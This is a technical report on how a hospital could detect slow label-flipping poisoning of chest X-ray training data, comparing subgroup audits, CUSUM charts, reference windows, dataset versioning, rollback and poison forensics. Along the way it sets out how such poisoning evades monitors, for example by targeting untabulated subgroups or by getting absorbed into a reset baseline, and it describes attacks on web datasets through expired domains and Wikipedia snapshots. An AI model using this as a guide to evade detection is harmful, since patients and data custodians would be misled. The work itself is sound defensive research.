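| 0.1 points | 2.1 | 9.7 |
| 0.3 points | 0.9 | 7.7 |
| 0.5 points | 0.6 | 5.9 |
| 1 point | 0.3 | 3.4 |

(The table uses the same σ for a month as for a year. Single months probably vary more, which would lower the last column.)

With natural variation (σ) of 0.3 points, the large batch is still visible in the yearly total, but the slow attack is not. A bigger hospital group would not solve this, because more X-rays reduce the standard error but not σ. At this σ, the signal from one year can't exceed 1, however many X-rays the group collects. Pooling several years would help if they varied independently, but reaching two standard errors would take about five years of steady tampering.

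The best argument that slow poisoning is harder to detect is that ordinary changes in the number of pneumonia patients can hide it. An insider can benefit from a mild winter without knowing anything about the hospital's statistics. The number of pneumonia patients that month has little effect on whether an adversarial image is detected, because the detector examines a single file.

A hospital can still tell a mild winter from an insider's changes if it breaks the pneumonia total down by subgroup and checks the labels against the X-rays. A mild winter should reduce pneumonia in many kinds of patients, and the labels will match the X-rays. The insider changes labels in only one subgroup, and those labels don't match the X-rays.

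### The argument that slow attacks are easy to notice

Pang and colleagues, who designed accumulative poisoning, say that ordinary poisoning gradually lowers the accuracy of a continuously trained model. They call this decline "relatively easy to perceive" and say it gives whoever monitors the model time to stop the training before the damage is beyond repair. This was part of their reason for designing a sudden attack.

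Their reasoning is sound for an attack that makes a model worse for everyone. A trend is easier to recognise than a single bad reading, and a slow decline gives people time to react. This reasoning also fits the statistics above, in which a steady shift of 0.3 points is invisible after one month but fairly clear after a year if nothing else changes.

It does not apply to an attack on a small subgroup, because overall accuracy may hardly decline. In the earlier example with 1,000 patients, accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, about half a standard error, while the false negative rate for patients under 20 tripled.

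A better argument against the claim is that a slow attack gives other people many opportunities to notice a false label. Suppose each of the 360 false labels has a 0.5% chance of being noticed, perhaps because a researcher happens to open that X-ray. The chance that somebody notices at least one is about 84%. The opportunities continue after the insider stops, for as long as the hospital keeps the data, and one discovery can lead to the rest if the hospital can look up who changed the label and what else that person changed.

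Someone can notice one false label without discovering the attack, for the reasons given above. But the insider has to hope that all 360 labels keep looking like accidents, even to people who examine them years later with better tools. By contrast, nobody can examine an adversarial image later if it wasn't stored.

### When the claim holds

Slow poisoning is harder to detect than a standard adversarial image when the hospital tracks only totals and the pneumonia share naturally varies by a few tenths of a percentage point a year. The adversarial image is then much easier to find, provided that the hospital runs a detector and investigates its alarms, including the false ones. Without a detector, the image may well go unnoticed too, and the hospital has no good reason to assume that slow poisoning is the bigger risk.

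The claim is wrong, or at least much too strong, when the hospital can trace each label back to its report and regularly does so for a sample of cases. The hospital then doesn't have to guess from the pneumonia share whether labels are missing. A false label that contradicts a signed report is visible in any season, whether it arrived in a batch of 30 or 360. If the report itself is false, the hospital has to check the X-ray, which is slower and less certain because radiologists disagree.

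The answer is less clear if the attacker tailors the adversarial image to the detector. Software detectors did badly when tested on such images, and the radiologists in the mammogram study missed many images altered in a different way. If the hospital also doesn't store the tailored image, it could be harder to find than a year of false labels. None of the experiments described here tested both attacks in the same hospital pipeline, so whether a tailored image is harder to detect than slow poisoning is a matter of judgement.

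Comparing poisoning with a single adversarial image understates its advantage to an attacker who wants to harm many patients. To make the software miss disease in 100 patients with adversarial images, the attacker would have to alter 100 X-rays. If each had an independent 5% chance of exposing the attack, the chance that all 100 would go undetected would be only 0.6%. A poisoned model can miss disease in 100 patients without anyone altering their X-rays.

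## What can a distribution-shift audit catch, and what does it miss?

A distribution-shift audit statistically compares recent data, or a model's recent outputs, with an older reference set. In the running example, where an insider flips 30 labels a month, an audit can catch the tampering in about two months if it counts pneumonia labels separately for patients under 20. Most monitors that researchers have tried on chest X-rays compare images and model outputs instead. Those monitors cannot detect flipped labels in new data, because flipping a label does not change the image.

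### What an audit compares

To compare images, an auditor runs each X-ray through a neural network that turns it into a list of numbers, called features, describing its appearance. A common test, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), then measures how similar the X-rays are within each set and between the two sets:

MMD² = average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the new set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

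If both sets come from the same source, the result is close to zero. To find out how large the result could get by chance, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the X-rays between the two sets and recalculates it. An alarm at the usual 5% level means fewer than about 5% of the shuffles gave a value as large as the original.

Metadata and labels are simpler to audit because the auditor can count them. The files record the scanner, view and patient's age, and the label table gives the share of X-rays with each diagnosis.

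To check for shifts in model outputs, the auditor keeps one version of the model fixed and compares its scores on old and new X-rays. The auditor can also check whether the relation between images and labels has changed, for instance by counting the X-rays that the fixed model flags but that are labelled "no finding", or by tracking the model's accuracy on newly labelled X-rays.

These comparisons are sensitive to different changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) separates three kinds of shift:

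- In a covariate shift, the mix of images changes, as when a hospital buys a new scanner.
- In a label shift, the share of each diagnosis changes, but X-rays with a given diagnosis look the same as before.
- In a concept shift, the images stay the same and the labelling changes.

Label flipping is a concept shift. The insider changes P(*y* | *x*), the probability of label *y* given image *x*, but not P(*x*), the distribution of images. The hospital would have received the same 10,000 X-rays that month without the insider, so a test that uses only the images, the metadata or the scores of a fixed model gives the same result either way, however many X-rays are collected.

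After the developer retrains on the false labels, the new model may give young patients lower scores. Comparing its scores with the old model's could reveal the drop, but a hospital that sets a new reference for each new model could not make that comparison.

### Counting pneumonia by subgroup

The 30 false labels lower the month's pneumonia share among all 10,000 X-rays by less than one standard error. But they all belong to patients under 20, who account for only 1,000 of the X-rays. In that group, the share falls from 15% to 12%. The standard error for 1,000 X-rays is 1.13 percentage points, so the share falls by 2.7 standard errors in one month.

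The hospital doesn't know in advance which subgroup to watch, and each extra group it tests adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose it tests the 17 overlapping groups from Kulkarni and colleagues' experiments. For a single group, a threshold of about two standard errors in either direction gives a 5% chance of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction, a simple and cautious fix, divides that 5% by 17, which raises the threshold to about 3.0 standard errors.

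The first month's fall would cross that threshold only about 37% of the time. After two months, the group has 2,000 X-rays and a standard error of 0.80 points. The fall is then 3.8 standard errors, which gives the audit about an 81% chance of catching it. By then the insider has flipped 60 labels. If the developer trains on the last 12 months of data, the flipped labels make up 3.3% of the subgroup's pneumonia cases, compared with 20% after a year of tampering.

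A threshold of 3.0 still allows a 5% chance of a false alarm every month, or up to about 46% over a year. Keeping the chance of a false alarm at 5% for the whole year means correcting for 204 tests, which raises the threshold to 3.7. Detection would then probably take three months. It would also take about three months at a threshold of 3.0 if each report covered an average of 1.7 images, as in MIMIC-CXR, because the group would have fewer independent labels.

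Detection depends on examining the right subgroup. If the hospital's youngest age band is "under 40" and contains 3,000 X-rays a month, the same 30 labels lower its share by one point, or 1.5 standard errors, and the expected fall takes four months to reach the threshold. If the hospital divides patients only by sex, the monthly fall in each half is about 0.6 standard errors. If an insider picks patients by something the hospital doesn't tabulate, such as their insurer, the changes may not show up in any of the 17 groups.

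The seasons matter here too, but the hospital can compare the under-20s with everyone else in the same month. This removes any seasonal change that affects all ages equally, though it would not remove the effect of an outbreak among schoolchildren. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is 1.19 points, so the fall is still 2.5 standard errors.

### Fixed, growing and sliding reference windows

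An audit estimates the normal share from a stretch of past data called the reference window. A fixed window always covers the same stretch, such as the year before a model went into use. A growing window starts with that stretch and adds each new month. A sliding window moves forward with time and might cover only the month before the one under test.

Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, worked out which changes each choice can never reveal, even with unlimited data. They assume that the audit compares the data in two windows using a distance that is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Let *f*(*t*) be the probability at time *t* of some kind of record, such as an X-ray of a young patient with a pneumonia label. Their theorem states that a change goes undetected exactly when

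average of *f* over the reference window = average of *f* over the test window

for every kind of record and every pair of windows that the audit compares. The choice of distance makes no difference to the result.

| Reference window | Changes it cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| Sliding, as long as the test window | Any pattern that repeats exactly with each window length |
| Fixed | Any such repeating pattern that starts after the reference period and has the same average as that period |
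| Growing | Any change within the initial reference period, if the data then stay constant at that period's average |

These blind spots can be useful. They are why comparing whole years removes the seasonal pattern. Hinder and colleagues used the same idea to look for leaks in a drinking-water network. When they compared one day's pressure data with the next, the detector flagged weekends, because people use water differently then. When they compared week-long windows, it mainly detected the leak.

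They also simulated streams of 1,000 data points, with 500 runs for each setup, and the results matched the theory in all but one case. The sliding windows missed a repeating pattern that a growing reference caught. Running two schemes side by side therefore leaves fewer changes undetected.

A steady ramp, such as a pneumonia share that falls a little every month, does not fit any row of the table. It never repeats or levels off, so all three schemes would detect it with unlimited data. With a hospital's limited data, detection depends heavily on the choice of window.

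Suppose the audit starts with 12 clean months as its reference and tests one new month at a time, and the sliding window covers only the previous month. In the ramp, the subgroup's pneumonia share falls by 0.2 points a month. The insider in the running example causes a step instead, where the share falls by 3 points in the first month and then stays constant.

| Month of tampering | Ramp: fixed | Ramp: growing | Ramp: sliding | Step: fixed | Step: growing | Step: sliding |
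|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 12 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 24 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

(Expected fall below the reference, in percentage points.)

The difference between two single months of 1,000 X-rays each has a standard error of 1.6 points. The sliding window compares each month with the one before, so the ramp appears as a difference of an eighth of a standard error each month. The step appears as a difference of 1.9 standard errors, but only in the month it occurs, because every later comparison is between two tampered months. The growing window does better, but false labels gradually enter its baseline.

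Longer sliding windows are much more sensitive to the ramp, but they take longer to reveal it. Once the ramp has lasted two years, two consecutive 12-month windows differ by 2.4 points, more than five standard errors. A fixed reference avoids both the low sensitivity of short windows and the delay of long ones, but it becomes outdated as scanners and patients change, and after a few years the audit may raise alarms almost constantly.

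### Adding up small differences

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, is designed for small changes that persist. Instead of judging each month separately, it keeps a running total of how far the results have been below normal. Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, describe it as better suited to small, gradual shifts than methods based on windows. The total for downward shifts is:

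*S*ᵢ = min(0, *S*ᵢ₋₁ + *x*ᵢ − μ₀ + *k*)

Here *x*ᵢ is the latest month's pneumonia share and μ₀ is the normal share. The allowance *k* makes the total drift back to zero when nothing is wrong, and the test raises an alarm when the total falls below −*h*. A second total, with the signs reversed, tracks increases. Common settings are *k* = σ/2 and *h* = 4σ, where σ is the normal month-to-month variation.

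For patients under 20, σ is 1.13 points, so *k* is about 0.56 and *h* about 4.5. If the share is exactly 12% each month, the total falls by about 2.4 points a month and sets off the alarm after two months, when it reaches −4.9. For all patients together, σ is only 0.36 points, but the share falls by only 0.3 points. The total then falls by 0.12 points a month and takes 12 months to reach its limit.

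Lowering *h* makes the test faster but produces more false alarms.

| Threshold *h* | Average delay, all patients | Average delay, under 20 | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 8 months | 2.0 months | 5 years |
| 4σ | 11 months | 2.5 months | 14 years |
| 5σ | 14 months | 2.9 months | 39 years |

(Approximate values for one chart that tracks both directions, assuming that the share otherwise varies only by chance.)

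A hospital that runs a separate chart for each of 17 groups, with *h* at 4σ, would get a false alarm about every 10 months. To bring that back to one every 14 years, it would have to raise *h* to about 6.8σ, which would increase the average delay for the under-20s to 3.8 months. That is still much shorter than the delay with a single chart of all patients.

These figures are too optimistic if the mix of patients changes. *Risk-adjusted zero-inflated Poisson CUSUM charts for monitoring influenza surveillance data* simulates charts designed to give one false alarm per 400 normal cases. In several simulations, charts that ignored differences between patients gave one per 267 to 443 cases, while charts that adjusted for them stayed very close to 400.

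In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) used adjusted charts to monitor two commercial chest X-ray products in the UK's National Health Service. For each finding, they estimated how often the software should report it given the patient's age and sex, then tested whether the odds had doubled or halved. They ran 5,000 simulations per finding to set a limit with a false-alarm probability of about 5%. The charts signalled few drifts. Some of the authors work for the company that makes the monitoring platform.

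Luis and colleagues monitored the software's outputs, so their charts would not detect flipped labels. A hospital could run the same kind of chart on its labels, but it should tune the chart to a smaller change, since the insider reduces the odds of a pneumonia label among young patients by only 23%. It would also need to keep its records for longer, because an audit for gradual poisoning may need to go back years. The platform in the study stored raw monitoring data for 30 days, and the researchers collected one site's data too late, so they could report these results for only one of their two sites.

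### What monitors have detected in real chest X-rays

The COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers a large change with a known date. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. Their model's average AUROC across 14 findings stayed fairly stable through the first wave, but a test that combined image features with model outputs detected the change after a delay.

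*CheXstray* (2022) combines metadata, image appearance and model outputs into one drift score. The score agreed with the model's performance without using current labels. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues, 2024) introduced a successor, MMC+, and applied it to 90,581 chest X-ray studies from Massachusetts General Hospital, comparing each 30-day window with a fixed reference from October to December 2019. The score was steady at first, then rose rapidly in mid-March 2020, when the pandemic reached Massachusetts.

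With a threshold set without using the drift period, MMC+ missed 27 of the 479 windows after the state declared an emergency and raised no false alarms before the declaration. These counts overstate the strength of the evidence, because the window moved forward one day at a time, so neighbouring windows shared almost all their data, and the whole result comes from one very large event.

The Massachusetts study also shows that drift and harm are only loosely related. The AUROC for pneumonia was within its normal range in 91% of windows when the score was below the threshold and in 51% when it was above, but above the threshold the AUROC tended, if anything, to be slightly better than before. The AUROC for an enlarged heart fell sharply. According to the metadata, staff had started taking far more X-rays from front to back, which makes the heart look bigger and may explain the drop.

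Kore and colleagues also simulated smaller changes by adding more patients of one kind to a set of 4,000 X-rays. Their combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but required a 30% increase for those aged 65 or over, and they could not explain the difference. For male patients, it required a 40% increase. With 500 X-rays, it missed even the largest increase in men. If about half of the patients were initially men, counting them would have easily revealed a 40% increase, even with 500 X-rays. Counting is the better method whenever the hospital records the relevant attribute.

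In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) tried to identify what kind of shift had happened. They used two chest X-ray datasets, RSNA Pneumonia and PadChest, along with mammograms and eye scans, and altered the mix of patients, diseases or scanners by choosing which images to include. A test of model outputs was best at finding changes in how common a disease was, but on chest X-rays it caught fewer than 5% of changes in the balance of men and women. Tests of image features caught those changes far more often, especially when the features came from a network trained without labels.

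Their method runs both tests. If either finds a shift, it proceeds as follows:

1. Estimate from the model's scores how common the disease is in the new images.
2. Resample the reference set so that the disease is equally common there.
3. Compare the image features again. If the difference has disappeared, the cause was a change in how common the disease is.
4. If a difference remains, the images themselves have changed. A further comparison of model outputs shows whether the disease has also become more or less common.

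Across all the datasets, the method correctly identified a change in disease frequency 85% of the time with 500 new images and 95% with 1,000. When the researchers changed both the sex ratio and the frequency of pneumonia, the method used 1,000 images and recognised the combination in 97% of trials on the RSNA data and 75% on PadChest.

The method has no category for changed labelling and doesn't use the labels of new images. If the insider's X-rays were otherwise normal, it would correctly report no shift. But a hospital could compare the estimate from step 1 with the recorded labels. If the scores imply that 15% of young patients have pneumonia and the labels give 12%, either the model or the labels are wrong. Roschewitz and colleagues did not test this use, and it requires a well-calibrated model that was not trained on the false labels.

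Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested whether an alarm indicates harm. They altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring or rotating them, and ran two public models on the altered images. A monitor of image features raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and a monitor of model outputs did so in 52%. They then changed the features inside each model in ways that mathematically could not affect its outputs. The feature monitor flagged all six of these harmless changes, and the output monitor flagged none.

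Badea and colleagues had required in advance an average AUROC of at least 0.75, but their two models reached only 0.73 and 0.71. Two better models gave the same result for harmless changes, so the first two models' weak performance probably doesn't explain it.

None of these studies appears to have tested a monitor against deliberate poisoning. Their drifts came from the pandemic, a different selection of patients or altered images, so the detection rates can't be used to estimate how often a hospital would catch an insider who changes labels. The only figures here for that are the calculations from the running example.

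Merkow and colleagues leave out the radiologists' reports because, they argue, a monitor of report content cannot separate real changes in the data from a new radiologist, template or policy. That is sensible for judging whether a finished model still suits its patients, but for a developer who retrains on labels from those reports, it leaves out the data that the insider changes.

### Why an alarm does not reveal intent

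*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends that after an alarm the hospital look for the root cause with the model's developer, clinicians, IT staff and statisticians. Kore and colleagues warn that no trustworthy automatic method exists for finding the cause of a drift.

Most distribution shifts have benign causes. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* lists clinical protocol changes, seasonal effects, human behaviour and errors. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) notes that patient selection can make a disease seem more or less common. Comparing several kinds of data at least narrows down the possible causes.

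| What the audit compares | Insider flips labels of young patients | New scanner | Mild winter | New rule for recording uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image features | No change | Change | Slight change | No change |
| Metadata | No change | Change | Little change | No change |
| Share of pneumonia labels | Falls in one subgroup | Usually no change | Falls in most groups | Changes in most groups |
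| Scores from a fixed model | No change | May change | Fall slightly | No change |
| Share of "no finding" X-rays that a fixed model flags | Rises in one subgroup | May change | Little change | Changes in most groups |

(Typical patterns, assuming that only one thing changes at a time.)

An auditor can use the last row to distinguish an insider's label flips from a real drop in pneumonia during a mild winter. Suppose the hospital still has a model from before the tampering, which flags 75% of patients with pneumonia and 12.5% of patients without it. In a normal month, 850 of the 1,000 young patients are labeled "no finding", and the model flags about 106 of them, or 12.5%. If a mild winter lowers the pneumonia share to 12%, 880 patients have that label and the model still flags 12.5% of them. If the insider instead changes 30 pneumonia labels to "no finding", 880 patients also have that label,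 but the model flags about 22 of the 30 mislabeled patients, which raises the flagged share to 14.6%.

That rise is 1.9 standard errors after one month and 3.3 after three. It is weaker than the fall in the pneumonia share, but a mild winter would not cause it. An audit that checks the images and the label counts separately can miss this kind of change. Hinder and colleagues make the same point about tests that check one feature at a time. For example, if a faulty labelling tool gave some pneumonia labels to the wrong patients, the images and the label counts could both look normal.

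A change in recording practice is harder to rule out, because it also alters the relation between image and label. If radiologists start to write "possible infection" where they used to write "pneumonia", the labelling tool may stop counting those cases. Such a change would normally affect patients of all ages. But if one radiologist reads most of the young patients' X-rays and starts wording reports differently, the statistics could look exactly like the insider's work. The auditor then has to look at the X-rays and ask the radiologist.

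The feedback loop between the software's output and the radiologists' reports can also shift the labels without tampering. At one of the two sites in the study by Luis and colleagues, readers accepted the software's findings increasingly often over the three months, possibly because of automation bias, a tendency to trust a machine too readily.

The usual response to drift can make poisoning worse. In *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) criticise most drift-handling methods for assuming that a change is harmless and that updating the model will fix it. They were writing about attackers who alter the inputs to a finished model. When the training data itself is poisoned, a developer who responds to a drift alarm by giving recent data more weight raises the share of false labels the model learns from.

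Resetting the monitor has a similar risk. Merkow and colleagues recalibrated theirs with a new reference period, October to December 2020, and its score returned to the acceptable range. They advise hospitals to audit a new reference period before using it. If the hospital in the example skipped that audit and used the tampered months as its reference, a pneumonia share of 12% among young patients would count as normal, and the alarm would stop while the insider kept tampering with the data.

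## What can dataset versioning catch, and what does it miss?

Dataset versioning saves identifiable snapshots of the training data so that a developer can compare them and restore an old one. It can show exactly which labels changed after the records were stored, whereas a statistical audit can only infer from totals that something changed. But versioning doesn't reveal labels that were already false when they arrived, because it stores them the same way as true ones. It is also less useful for undoing gradual poisoning than for undoing a single bad batch, because the false labels arrive a few at a time over many versions.

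### How versioning works

Versioning relies on cryptographic hashes, which are short codes that software computes from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 64-character code for a file of any size. Changing a single pixel of an X-ray produces a completely different code, and there is no known practical way to make another file with the original's code.

A developer can create a version of a dataset as follows:

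1. Compute the hash of each X-ray and each report when it arrives.
2. Write a manifest, a list with one line per record that gives the hashes, the label, the source hospital and the date.
3. Compute the hash of the manifest. This one code identifies the whole version, because any change to an image or a label changes it.
4. Sign the code with a private key, so that others can check who issued the manifest and whether anyone has altered it since.
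5. For each model trained on this version, record the manifest's code, the training program, the starting weights and the random seed.

Comparing two manifests produces a diff, which is a list of the records added, removed or changed. Old versions take up little extra space because the developer stores each unchanged image only once. In the running example, the archive grows from 200,000 to 320,000 X-rays over a year. Twelve complete monthly copies would hold about 3.2 million images, but with versioning the developer stores only 320,000.

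In rough outline, the open-source tool DVC stores data files under their hashes and lists the hashes in small text files, which developers track with Git, a version control system for code. DVC usually uses MD5, which can detect accidental changes but is no longer safe against deliberate forgery. A hospital that worries about insiders should add signed SHA-256 hashes.

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends a signed ledger of data changes that allows only new entries. The US National Security Agency (NSA) issued this guidance jointly with CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. Under the guidance, whoever revises the data should sign the revision, and a permanently cropped or resized image should become a new entry. Before each training run, the developer should check the database's certificate and, if the check fails, abort the training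 and audit the whole database. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) lists operators of critical infrastructure, which in the United States includes hospitals, among the guidance's intended readers.

### When the label becomes false

What versioning can catch depends on whether the insider acts before or after the developer registers the record in a manifest, and on whether the insider has permission to edit the manifest.

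| When the label becomes false | Hash check | Diff | What exposes the false label |
|---|---|---|---|
| After registration, without permission | Fails | Not needed | An automatic check before training |
| After registration, through an authorised edit | Passes | Lists the edit | Someone who reviews the edits |
| Before registration | Passes | Lists only a new record | The original report or a second reading of the X-ray |

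An unauthorised change is the easiest to catch, provided the insider can't also replace the manifest. Someone who can write to both the dataset and the manifest can change a label and recompute the codes to match. The signature prevents this only if the insider doesn't have the signing key, so people who edit labels should not hold it.

An authorised edit passes every hash check because the developer's own system issues a new manifest for it. A diff between dataset versions still makes malicious edits much easier to find. Suppose staff correct 200 labels in a normal month, and 10 of these corrections change the label for a patient under 20 from pneumonia to "no finding". The insider's 30 edits raise that count to 40. If the count normally varies only by chance, 40 is more than nine standard deviations too high. Counting pneumonia labels in the same group gave a signal of only 2.7 standard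 errors in the first month. A reviewer could also check all 230 edits by hand, but checking the month's 10,000 new X-rays that way would be impractical.

The diff is less helpful in a month when the developer updates the labelling tool, because thousands of labels may change at once. The developer can run the new tool on the stored reports and set aside every change that it reproduces, which leaves the changes made by people.

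If a label is already false when the record is registered, the diff shows only an ordinary new record. The best protection is to register data as early as possible, ideally when the radiologist signs the report. If the manifest contains the report's hash and the version of the labelling tool, anyone can regenerate the label later and compare it with the stored one. This exposes any changes an insider made to the label table between the archive and the training set. It doesn't help if the report is false or if a human reader supplied the label. The NSA guidance describes a similar limit for content credentials, which are signed records of a media file's origin and edits. They help people judge whether a file is authentic, but cannot establish on their own that its content is true.

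### What hashes fixed for web datasets

The best-known argument for hashes comes from web image datasets. Some of these contain only web addresses and captions, so each developer downloads the images separately. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) found that an attacker could buy expired domains that appear in such a list and replace the images there. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two very large datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M.

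Publishing a hash with each address stops this attack completely, because the developer can discard any image that no longer matches its hash. Six of the ten datasets in the study adopted hashes after the researchers contacted the maintainers. Hashes don't help if nobody checks them, though. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could verify them.

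Hash checks also reject harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often resize or recompress images, so a strict check would have rejected 62% of those still online. A hospital would have the same problem if it exported its X-rays again with different compression. Correcting a date in the file would also change the hash, so it makes sense to hash the pixels and metadata separately. Carlini and colleagues considered perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes to an image, but an attacker can design an image to fool these hashes.

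The attacker in that study could change images but not captions, and the defence relies on honest maintainers and a list that no insider has corrupted. A hospital insider who flips labels has access to the list and doesn't need to touch an image. The success of hashes on web datasets is therefore weak evidence that they would stop this insider.

The same paper describes how a snapshot can preserve vandalism that has since been removed from the live source. Wikipedia releases copies of its articles on a known schedule, so an attacker can vandalise a page just before it is copied. Editors soon repair the live page, but the vandalism stays in the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, though the estimate doesn't account for safeguards such as limits on how fast one person can edit. They suggest holding back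 each snapshot while editors remove vandalism from it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%.

A hospital could likewise hold each intake batch for a few weeks, so that amended reports and corrected labels arrive before training starts. But few people look at old labels, so the insider's changes would probably go unnoticed for longer than any reasonable wait. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their defence may fail against subtle changes over time that look valid to a human reviewer.

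### Does a slow change mean drift?

According to the NSA guidance, a slow change in a model's performance is more likely to come from drift than from poisoning, while an abrupt and dramatic change is more likely to come from an attack.

The first half is reasonable as a judgment of likelihood, because drift is common and attacks are presumably rare. But it is a poor rule for deciding what to investigate, because gradual poisoning is slow and would always count as drift. The guidance also recommends regular retraining on the latest data to reduce drift, which would give the developer more of the insider's labels.

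The second half is doubtful even for ordinary data. One of the guidance's examples of drift is a data source that switches from miles to kilometres, which is an abrupt change. A new scanner or labelling tool can also change a hospital's data overnight. Developers can't tell the cause of a change from its speed, so they need to look at the records behind it, and the diff at least shows which records someone edited.

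### Searching for the guilty version

Stored versions also let a developer work out when a model's behaviour changed. Suppose the model now misses 45% of pneumonia cases in patients under 20, up from 25% a year ago, and one corrupted batch caused the whole increase. The developer has 12 monthly versions, each of which includes all earlier data. Retraining on every version would find the bad one, but it is quicker to halve the search each time:

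1. Retrain on version 6. The FNR is about 25%, so the corruption came later.
2. Retrain on version 9. The FNR is about 45%, so it came in month 7, 8 or 9.
3. Retrain on version 7. The FNR is about 25%, so it came in month 8 or 9.
4. Retrain on version 8. The FNR is about 45%, so month 8 is the guilty one.

Four retrainings are always enough for 12 versions, and seven are enough for 100. If the developer kept the old models, testing those first takes less work than retraining. However, the training program may have changed between releases, and retraining with a single program rules out that change as the cause.

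Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that the FNR instead rises by one point a month, from 25% to 37%, and that retraining on the same data with a new random seed typically moves it two points up or down. The developer calls a version bad if its FNR is above 31%, the midpoint of that range. Version 6 has an expected FNR of exactly 31%, so the first step is equally likely to label it good or bad.

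If the random variation follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points, the search identifies month 6 or 7 as the source about 59% of the time. It stops there because that is where the average crosses the chosen threshold, though nothing unusual happened in those months. A developer who removed only that month's data would leave eleven twelfths of the false labels in place.

Comparing neighbouring versions is no better. The later version has more poison, but after one retraining of each it would look *better* than the earlier one about 36% of the time. If the developer retrains each version *n* times and averages the results, the standard error of the difference is:

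standard error = 2 × √(2/*n*) points

For a one-point difference to equal two standard errors, *n* must be 32, so comparing just two months takes 64 retrainings.

Retraining all 12 versions once and fitting a straight line to the results works much better. The slope is one point a month with a standard error of about 0.17, so the upward trend is clear. But the developer needs enough test cases. If the frozen test set contains only 12 young patients with pneumonia, one more missed patient raises the FNR by eight points, and a rise of one point a month will be hard to see.

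A clear trend can come from poisoning or from a real change in the patients or the reports. To find out whether the labels caused the trend, the developer can have radiologists correct the young patients' labels in the latest version, then retrain on the same images. If the FNR falls back to about 25%, the labels were the cause, although they may have been wrong by accident.

### Going back to a clean version

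After discovering an attack, a hospital can put an older model back into use while it investigates. It then has to decide which data to trust. The cumulative-sum chart described earlier gives a rough start date, since the attack probably began soon after the last month when the running total was zero. Chance can shift this estimate, and an insider may have started with a few changes too small to affect the chart, so it is safer to assume an earlier date.

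Each extra month of rollback discards more good data. In the running example, rolling back a year discards 120,000 X-rays to remove 360 false labels, or more than 300 correctly labelled images for each false one. Rolling back six months keeps half of those X-rays but leaves 180 false labels, which make up 4.6% of the subgroup's pneumonia cases in the remaining archive. The older data may also be a poor match for the hospital's current scanners and patients, which was the reason for retraining.

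Discarding X-rays when only their labels are false wastes usable images. The developer can regenerate the labels if the reports are intact, or have radiologists reread the suspicious group if they aren't. Over the year, 10,560 X-rays of patients under 20 arrived without a pneumonia label, including the 360 falsely labeled ones. Reading them all would take 176 hours at a minute each. A quicker method is to start from one false edit and use the ledger to find the same account's other changes. This doesn't require a start date, but it fails if several people share the account.

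Rolling back to a version from before the poisoned model's release removes the false labels that the model led radiologists to write, which correcting the insider's edits would leave in place.

### Tracing a wrong answer to the training data

If nobody knows which labels are false, auditors may still be able to trace them from a patient the model misclassified. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that takes one misclassified input and searches the training data for the samples responsible. The tool divides the samples into two clusters according to how they affect the model's weights, then adjusts the model to approximate one that was never trained on the first cluster. If the adjusted model is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, the tool treats that cluster as harmless and sets it aside. It then divides the remaining samples again, and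 repeats the process until it can't remove any more. The adjustment is faster than retraining and avoids the randomness of a new training run.

The researchers tested the tool on image and malware classifiers, using six kinds of poisoning attack. In every test, at least 98.4% of the samples it flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned samples. Most runs took between a few minutes and three and a half hours. If it matched those minimum rates on the insider's 360 false labels, it would find about 348 of them and wrongly flag about six other samples. Even six errors matter if the results lead to an accusation, which is why the researchers consider high precision essential.

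They did not test it on X-rays, or on false labels spread over a subgroup. Their attacks used triggers or targeted chosen inputs, so they knew the poison had caused each error they traced. The cause of a missed pneumonia is less clear. In the earlier example with 1,000 patients, the poisoned model missed nine young patients, but the clean model would have missed three of them anyway. An investigator who started from one of those three would be trying to trace the mistake to poison that didn't cause it.

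Unbalanced data is another difficulty. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that this tool and a similar one, GAS, performed less well when the training data was unbalanced, as it is in most chest X-ray datasets. The paper also extends tracing to federated learning. The coordinating server stores the shared model and each participant's update at certain rounds, and later uses them to trace a misclassification to those responsible. This is a form of versioning for updates, but it can't work if the system hides individual updates from the server.

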